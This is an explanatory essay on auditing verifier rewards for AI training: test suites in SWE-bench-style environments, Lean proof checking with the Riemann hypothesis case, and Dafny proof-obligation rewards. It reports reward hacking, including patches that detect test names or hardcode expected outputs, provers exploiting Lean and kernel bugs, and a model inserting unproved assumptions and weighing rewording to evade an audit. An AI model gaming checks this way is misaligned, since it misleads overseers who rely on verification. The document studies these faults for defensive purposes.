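In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such flaws in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a language model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches in each task's container. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 25 of 127 passed, and at least one passed on 14 of the 49 tasks.

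Some of these patches could have been correct, so Rajan compared each one with the correct fix. Some differed from it only in spacing or comments. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both versions. In three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed matched the correct fix. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, where a patch with different behavior passed. Gupta and Joshi quote a higher figure of 28.5% from an earlier version of the audit, which lacked this check.

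The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Any difference from the correct fix | A difference on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch can differ from the official fix and still be a valid solution, so the last column is the safer measure. But some patches were plainly wrong. One checked for the names of the test functions and applied the fix only when they were running. Another returned the exact text the test expected, whatever the input. On R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result accepted a wrong patch. The range is wide because the full patches were not saved, and on two of the four tasks the attacker's description of its patch matched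 the correct fix.

Wrong patches can still pass the tests in the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Rajan looked for such patches on 100 of the 642 repaired tasks and found them on 23. One patch answered queries by looking them up in a table of the 16 queries used in the tests.

These figures show what the tests would let through, but a model in training may not search for loopholes. To find out how often tests had rewarded wrong code in practice, Rajan ran 873 of the SWE-smith attempts alongside the correct fixes. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the issue describes. A reviewing model judged most of these differences harmless, such as a different ordering, but judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong. A stricter reading of two reviews gives 6.4%, and a looser one gives 10.5%. The rate of wrong fixes was 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training attempts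 and 2.3% for a newer set from Nvidia. No person checked these judgments. In one experiment, training on weak tests barely changed accuracy on new problems.

Audits of public leaderboards also report different error rates. Rajan confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches on the DeepSWE benchmark, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits used different attempts and different rules for confirming an error. Rajan counted a fix as wrong only if there was a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a lower bound.

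### What tests leave out

A patch that behaves correctly may still be hard to read or break the project's conventions. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, consider behavior, readability and conventions before they merge a patch into the main code.

The evaluation organization METR has twice compared whether code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The passing patches still saved work, but less than the test results suggested. The reviewers estimated that a person would need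 26 minutes on average to finish one, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch.

For the second comparison, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled its results to make 68% a perfect score. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

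After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when judged by maintainers than by tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue, which the tests were supposed to catch. METR found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

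The comparison favored the models in that METR told maintainers not to penalize missing tests. But each model had only a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The maintainers' verdicts are also fallible, since they rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

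Security faults are particularly easy for tests to miss, because most tests check that software does what it should, not that it refuses what an attacker might try. Rajan found a SWE-smith attempt that had passed its tests even though its login service no longer required an encrypted connection. A patch in the R2E-Gym data sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website when the setting was meant to prevent that. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, an option meant to block untrusted arguments could pass by rejecting only the two used in the tests. These are individual cases, so they do not show how common such faults are.

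### Generating better tests

The usual reply is that models can write more and better tests. HumanEval's larger test set supports this, and developers can also train a model to write them. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write tests for programs known to be correct. Tests that crashed or wrongly failed the program lost points, and passing tests earned more points if they ran more of the program's branches. At first the model mostly wrote easy tests of ordinary inputs, so the researchers made the reward rise steeply near full coverage. The trained model's tests agreed with correct code more often than GPT-3.5's did and covered more branches.

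But correct code also passes a test that checks almost nothing, and HumanEval's reduced test sets showed that coverage is a poor guide to whether tests catch faults. A better measure is whether the tests can be used to pick the best of several candidate programs. Shi and colleagues report that their model also improved this selection.

Rajan found that generated tests for large projects often reject correct fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block the wrong patches from the audit, and Rajan ran them on the correct fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. One used the wrong import path, and another required a function that encodes text for web pages to decode it. Adding these tests to a training environment would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Another model reviewed the tests and reported that seven tasks were repaired,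 but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was.

Running the tests works better than asking a model about them. A new test is useful if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it, and a computer can check both. Using this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. But the method needs a correct fix for comparison, and it only blocks wrong patches that someone has already found. A stronger attacker may find more, as Sonnet 5.5 did. The new tests also check only how the code behaves, so they would not help with the maintainers' complaints about style.

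## Checking mathematical proofs by computer

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a test suite tries a program on only some inputs. But somebody has to read the proof, and they may miss mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced with AI, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. None of the three came with a formal proof, which is written as code that a computer can check.

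### A statement, a proof and a kernel

In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are both code. This complete example says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b k m : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *k* and *m*, if *a* is twice *k* and *b* is twice *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice (*k* + *m*). The last line is the proof. Lean uses the two assumptions to replace *a* and *b*, then multiplies out the right-hand side, which leaves the same expression on both sides. Commands such as `rw`, short for "rewrite," are called tactics.

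Tactics are ordinary programs and may have bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them being correct. A tactic must produce a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. In that logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel can therefore check a proof much as a compiler checks that a program never passes text to a function that expects a number. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT class notes, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a tactic or a language model wrote it.

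The kernel can still accept a file that does not prove the claimed theorem. Anyone can declare a new axiom in one line, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it compiles with only a warning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends checking that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Most proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review.

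### Training on the kernel's verdicts

For training, a proof that Lean accepts can earn a reward of 1 and any other attempt 0, as with tests for code. Lean also reports either an error or what is left to prove after each tactic, so a prover (a model that writes formal proofs) can search for a proof one step at a time.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way, using a method descended from the Go programs. A network proposes tactics, a search explores the promising ones, and training favors the tactics that led to finished proofs. Few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into it, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did limited harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving the mistranslated statements. Such errors matter much more in an exam, so people translated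 the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three of the six, and a second system for geometry solved a fourth, which together reached silver-medal standard. A timeline from Lean dates the AlphaProof paper in *Nature* to November 2025.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, addresses the shortage of early successes by splitting theorems into smaller claims. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, sketches the proof in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` where each claim's proof should go. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to fill the gaps. When it fills all of them, the pieces form a complete proof. DeepSeek paired these proofs with the reasoning behind the sketches and used them as warm-up data. Training then continued with GRPO and a pass or fail reward from Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, presented at a conference in 2026, creates training problems of increasing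 difficulty and teaches the model to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages.

This work no longer requires a specialized prover. In the March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described a general-purpose AI that had proved a compression program correct without special training in theorem proving.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero), which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and under the hypothesis every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

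The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could referee it in the usual way, and its author could not vouch for every step. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Confidence in the result had to come from the computer check, which makes this the strongest case so far for relying on such a check.

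*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement in a single line of Lean. The line follows the informal version closely, but the translation has to be very literal. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula for the known exceptions is −2 times (*n* + 1), which keeps 0 off the list. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the statement also excludes 1.

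This wording was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on the work behind it the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A prover that writes its own statement can make the task easier, by accident or on purpose, but that was impossible here.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof one day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Community members wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

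The raw proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. According to Sutherland's records, one independent kernel, nanoda, checked it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checking on University of Waterloo servers and scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. His nanoda run found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) on which the results depend, and the proof used only the three standard axioms.

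The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, that is nearly all a mathematician would want from a checker, because the formal statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already vetted.

### Statements that miss their intent

A theorem is easy to misstate. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, including 0. This version compiles even though it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

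This error at least blocks a proof. Code that proves a true statement other than the intended one is more misleading. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

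An expert can spot these mismatches when the statement is short, but some statements run to thousands of lines. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take around 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones.

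According to the post, the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out a definition that leaves a group off the list, because the classification would then be false and have no valid proof. But it doesn't rule out a definition that lets in something extra, because the theorem would still be true and provable, only weaker than intended.

Other errors come from the way Lean treats arithmetic. Subtraction on natural numbers must return a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for library builders, but they can change what a statement means. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in FormalMath, a collection of competition and university problems. The task is to show that the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5 contains the set of numbers *a*²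 + 1, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The first set is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and the second is {2, 5, 10, …}, so the theorem is true. In Lean, however, *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 whenever *b* is below 4, so the first set shrinks to {5, 10, 17, …}. The Lean version of the theorem is false because this set no longer contains 2.

Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable. If a theorem assumes that *x* is greater than 3 and also less than 2, no *x* qualifies, so any conclusion about *x* holds. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, contained one about an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is *N*. The formal version assumed that no number below *N* is a period. This included 0, which is always a period because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could satisfy the assumptions,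 so a prover could finish the problem without doing any combinatorics.

### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards. They ran the programs on 13 releases of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements, and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

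| Release | Statements | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, one of seven versions | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, so they do not show that half of the 10,000 statements are wrong. A program flags a subtraction if it cannot prove that the result won't be negative, even when the problem rules this out in a form the program does not recognize. A language model that reviewed the warnings for ProverBench dismissed 35% of the findings there. One statement can also set off several warnings, which is why ProverBench has more findings than statements. The total counts 74 findings twice, because two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements.

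Exactly half of the certified cases (199) concern unsound axioms in ProverBench. Such an axiom is a defect, since a prover may be able to cite it instead of proving anything, but it does not mean that someone mistranslated the problem.

However, the programs miss most errors of meaning. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) used labels from another audit of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. That audit rated 204 of 367 original statements as unfaithful to the text, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues had only five certified faults for a similar version. The two audits checked for different things, and a statement can be provable but unfaithful.

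Developers often ask a language model whether a translation is faithful, but this is not yet reliable. In Mei and Douglas's tests on ProofNet, 21.4% of the statements that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted were wrong, as were 14.8% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted. Their method adds mechanical checks, such as evaluating formulas at sample points. It also replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, that would suggest the assumptions are contradictory. With this method, only 9.2% of the accepted statements were wrong, but it also flagged 14.7% of the correct ones, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.5 alone.

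Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

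### Bugs in proof assistants

Even when a theorem is stated correctly, the software can accept an incomplete proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, this could happen with `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a theorem to finish the current step. The command could leave a hidden `sorry` in the proof. If a particular type error followed, Lean stopped without a warning before passing the theorem to the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

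The kernel never received these theorems, so it made no mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to show that the model learned this loophole in training, but rewarding such proofs would certainly encourage them.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) reports another flaw outside the kernel, an error in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review and used it to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean displayed as checked. The flaw affects every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A clean build on that version would have been weaker evidence without the checkers that do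 not use Lean's own code.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious. They are typically demonstrated with a proof of False, a statement that no sound system can prove. Every other statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept a proof of any statement. In March 2026, researchers working with Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly known as Coq. A July 22 release note from Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug in Lean's kernel. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, but such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

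Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you will reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but it demonstrated a bug in the kernel and has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation. When someone defines a new type by nesting it inside another, the kernel generates a helper type. If a parameter did not appear in the type's fields, the helper type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could then lead to a proof of False.

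Lean's normal front end catches the invalid expression, so an author would not trigger the bug by accident. To trigger it, someone has to use a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported it on July 28, and the developers posted a fix within an hour.

### Comparator, exports and independent kernels

The Lean community's main tool against dishonest proofs is a program called comparator. It compares a trusted file containing only the statement with an untrusted file containing the proof, and confirms that both state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It also blocks shortcuts such as `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the result unchecked, so a compiler bug could allow a false statement to be proved.

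Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and those programs could tamper with Lean itself. To prevent this, users export the finished proof as plain data, which another program can check without running anything the prover wrote. This protected comparator users from Hulin's bug but not from Kumar's. Lean (2026) acknowledged in its note on the fix that Kumar's bug worked even with comparator. According to a later note from Lean, some other kernel bugs work with comparator too, unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

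The remaining option is to use independent kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. Kumar's proof is a counterexample, because it also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof used an expression that both kernels wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Lean reports another case in which nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel.

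Kernels are also less independent than they look if one is partly based on another. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself, with a proof that parts of it are correct, and that work exposed one soundness bug. But the checker's code for the kind of definition that Kumar exploited was ported from the official kernel, so it had the same flaw.

The checkers con-leche and con-ron go further, as each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. This guarantee covers flaws in Lean's logic and most programming mistakes, but it assumes that the computer and its compiler work correctly. The copies shipped with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the Riemann proof because they did not support one type of definition in it, so Sutherland needed a newer version of con-leche. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to exploit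 a flaw in every one of these checkers to pass them all, which seems very unlikely.

A training run is harder to protect than a single theorem because the model may make millions of attempts against one checker, and a working proof of False would earn the reward on every task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available checking for rewards. Most training proofs are far smaller than the Riemann proof, so running a second kernel on each successful proof should take little extra compute.

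### Solved problems and understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that a solved problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. The proxy used to be a good one, because nobody could prove a hard theorem without understanding a good deal about it, and others could learn from the proof.

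The Riemann proof, two months later, is close to the kind of case the declaration was about. Alpöge has said openly that the proof came before mastery of the surrounding mathematics. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the argument's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, but proves none of them outright.

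One reply is that a checked proof gives people something reliable to study. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to the work of explaining the new ideas. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes formal checking as a tool for improving one's own research, which AI has made available to any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They think a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean could greatly expand discovery, but that the current rush to formalize everything is likely to do lasting damage.

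The reply has some early support. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through comparator and six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Without a checker, nobody could have known that a proof no one fully understood still held after such large cuts. Sernau's group also posted an edition of about 300,000 lines meant for reading. Lean cannot measure which edition would teach a mathematician more.

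## Proving programs correct

A program verifier tries to prove that a program behaves correctly on every input, not only on those in a test suite. The programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must guarantee, and the verifier checks the code against it without running the code. Much of the research on training AI with verifiers uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

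### From a program to proof obligations

The beginner's guide from Dafny builds up to a search much like this one:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == key
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
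  {
    if a[i] == key { return; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold whenever the method returns. Together they mean that the result is the first position of `key`, or the length of the array if `key` is absent. A method can also have preconditions, marked `requires`, which any code that calls it must meet. Binary search, which is faster, would require a sorted array.

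The loop may run any number of times, so the verifier cannot follow each possible run. The programmer therefore adds loop invariants, statements that hold when the loop starts and after every pass. Here the second invariant says that no element before position `i` equals `key`. From the code and these annotations, Dafny derives proof obligations, the separate facts that must be true for the method to be correct:

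- When the loop starts, `i` is 0. No elements come before position 0, so the invariant holds.
- If the invariant holds before a pass and `a[i]` is not the key, it still holds after `i` goes up by one.
- If the loop runs to the end, `i` equals the length of the array, so the invariant now says that the key is nowhere in it.
- The program reads `a[i]` only when `i` is a valid position.
- The distance from `i` to the end of the array shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero, so the loop stops.

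These facts are stated for any array, so proving them covers arrays of every length and content. Dafny passes them to a solver, a program that proves logical formulas automatically, whereas a Lean user usually has to guide the proof.

Dafny may reject a program because the code and the specification disagree, or because the solver cannot find the proof. If the programmer deletes the invariants from a search function, Dafny rejects it even though the code still works. As a training signal, that rejection would be a false negative. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also warns of the opposite problem, where a program verifies because its specification is too weak.

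### Specifying a sort

Sorting is the usual example of an incomplete specification. A natural first specification is that the output must be in order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets it (course notes, *Week 9*). Appel (2013) has students prove that a program that fills the array with zeros meets it too. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives the example of a program that also meets it by writing 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the input.

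The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing as many times as before. For the input 3, 1, 3, the two conditions give these results:

| Output | In order | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes |

For a list of numbers, only one output can meet both conditions, so every program that verifies must return the right answer. The proof also gets longer. Insertion sort, the method in *Week 9*, puts one element at a time into a list that is already in order. Its proof has to show that each insertion keeps the list in order and neither loses nor adds an element.

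Even this specification may be incomplete. If a program sorts customer records by city, two customers in the same city can come out in either order, but a user may want them kept in their original order. The specification also sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds a sorted one would still pass verification.

### Training on proof obligations

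A verifier can supply a pass-or-fail reward, as a test suite does. But when a model has to write both a program and its proof, every attempt in a group may fail, which gives GRPO no training signal from that group. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tried a reward based on how many proof obligations the model met.

Training used two tasks, both with a fixed specification. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its invariants and other proof annotations, and has to restore the proof. In code generation, it has to write the program as well. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, see which proof obligations failed, and submit new versions, of which the best counts.

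The reward sorts obligations into postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as valid array positions), loop invariants and termination. If a task has *N* obligations of one kind and the verifier reports *e* failures, the score for that kind is *r* = (*N* − *e*)/*N*, or 0 if that would be negative. The overall share is a weighted average over the kinds that the task contains:

Ω = sum of (*w* × *r*) / sum of *w*

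For code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. If a program meets two of four postconditions and all its preconditions, the score Ω is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67. For repair, where the code is already correct, invariants have the highest weight. With equal weights, a program with nothing proved about its postcondition could score about as well as one whose postcondition had been proved for a simple case.

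The task fixes *N* in advance, so the model cannot raise its score by adding invariants that are trivially true. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. Changing the specification subtracts 1 from the score and removes the bonus, while telling the verifier to assume something unproved subtracts 3. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, which is better than submitting a proof with an unproved assumption.

These penalties were needed. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, failed the audit for such changes, depending on model size. After training, the largest model's rate was near zero. In one task that no program could satisfy, the model inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved. The audit caught it, but on the next turn the model considered whether different wording would get through. The audit checks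 only for a list of known constructs, so it could miss others.

For repair, Ma and colleagues also used hidden probes, which are annotations taken from a reference proof that the model never sees. The verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove each probe at the same place in the program. Each probe has to be checked separately rather than added to the loop as an invariant, because the verifier could assume an invariant while checking a pass through the loop, and the probe would then help to prove itself. Ma and colleagues dropped any probe that the verifier could prove without the model's annotations, which left most DafnyBench repair tasks with no probes.

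The second collection, SWE-Proof, builds on SWE-bench Verified. Each task asks for a Python program that models the behavior a real software fix requires, which a verifier called Nagini then checks. The results below are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on tasks held out from training:

| Training | DafnyBench code | DafnyBench repair | SWE-Proof code | SWE-Proof repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
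| None | 66.1% | 67.4% | 56.3% | 3.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% | – | – |
| Pass or fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% | – | – |
| Obligation reward | 93.5% | 76.7% | 100% | 68.8% |

The held-out sets are small. The obligation reward beat the pass-or-fail reward by 28 tasks on the 124 DafnyBench coding tasks, but by only two on the 129 repair tasks. Ma and colleagues also used scores on these same tasks to pick the best saved version of each model, which probably inflates all the trained results a little.

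Ma and colleagues attribute the gap on coding tasks to groups in which every attempt fails. That can only be part of the explanation, because the untrained model did about equally well on coding and repair, yet the pass-or-fail reward nearly matched partial credit on repair. The two rewards also differ in that pass-or-fail gives 0 to both honest failures and cheating attempts. Repair on SWE-Proof is better evidence for partial credit. Almost no attempts passed verification at first, so nearly all the early signal came from partial proofs. But Ma and colleagues did not report a pass-or-fail run there for comparison.

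Hidden probes contributed only indirectly to the coding results, because the coding tasks supply no reference proof. The probes helped train a second model, a proof specialist, which rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the better of the two versions counted. Without the specialist, the scores were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

Nagini checks the separate Python program, not the project's own code, so the 100% on SWE-Proof does not mean that the model fixed every bug. Ma and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the model also had to write a patch for the project, and the project's hidden tests graded it. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. In the last evaluation, Nagini verified 87.2% of the 109 Python programs, so at least 16 issues had a verified program but a patch that failed the tests. Some of those patches may have been correct,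 since OpenAI found flaws in this benchmark's tests.

### Rewarding better specifications

Ma and colleagues could train this way because somebody had already written the specifications. According to Dafny's guide, verification requires programmers to write annotations without bugs instead of code without bugs, which is often easier because annotations are shorter. This is less true of realistic software. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench but 117 in SWE-Proof, where the median reference program has 135 lines, including its specification.

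A model could write the specifications too, but the verifier's verdict is a poor reward for this, because any program satisfies a postcondition such as `ensures true`. Weak specifications can also prevent Dafny from verifying other parts of a program, because it checks each method using only the specifications of the methods it calls. If the specification of an absolute value method says only that the result is not negative, Dafny cannot prove that the method returns 3 when given 3, since a method that always returns 0 would also meet that specification.

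In April 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, used tests to reward specifications that rule out wrong behavior. They ran each program to get its real output, then had a language model suggest plausible wrong outputs. A good specification should reject these. One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The table compares three specifications, each stricter than the last:

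| Input | Real output | Wrong output | At least as large as every element | Also one of the elements | Also −1 for an empty array |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (empty) | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

All three specifications can pass the verifier. A specification scores 0.05 if the software can extract it from the model's response, another 0.15 if it compiles, and another 0.30 if the program verifies against it. It can score up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The three therefore score 0.625, 0.875 and 1. Empty specifications such as `ensures true` score 0.

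An earlier approach, ReForm, gave credit when a specification was at least as strong as a reference specification written in advance, but references can be weak too. One reference, for a method that reports whether a list contains an item, required only that the item be in the list if the method returns true. A method that always returns false would satisfy it.

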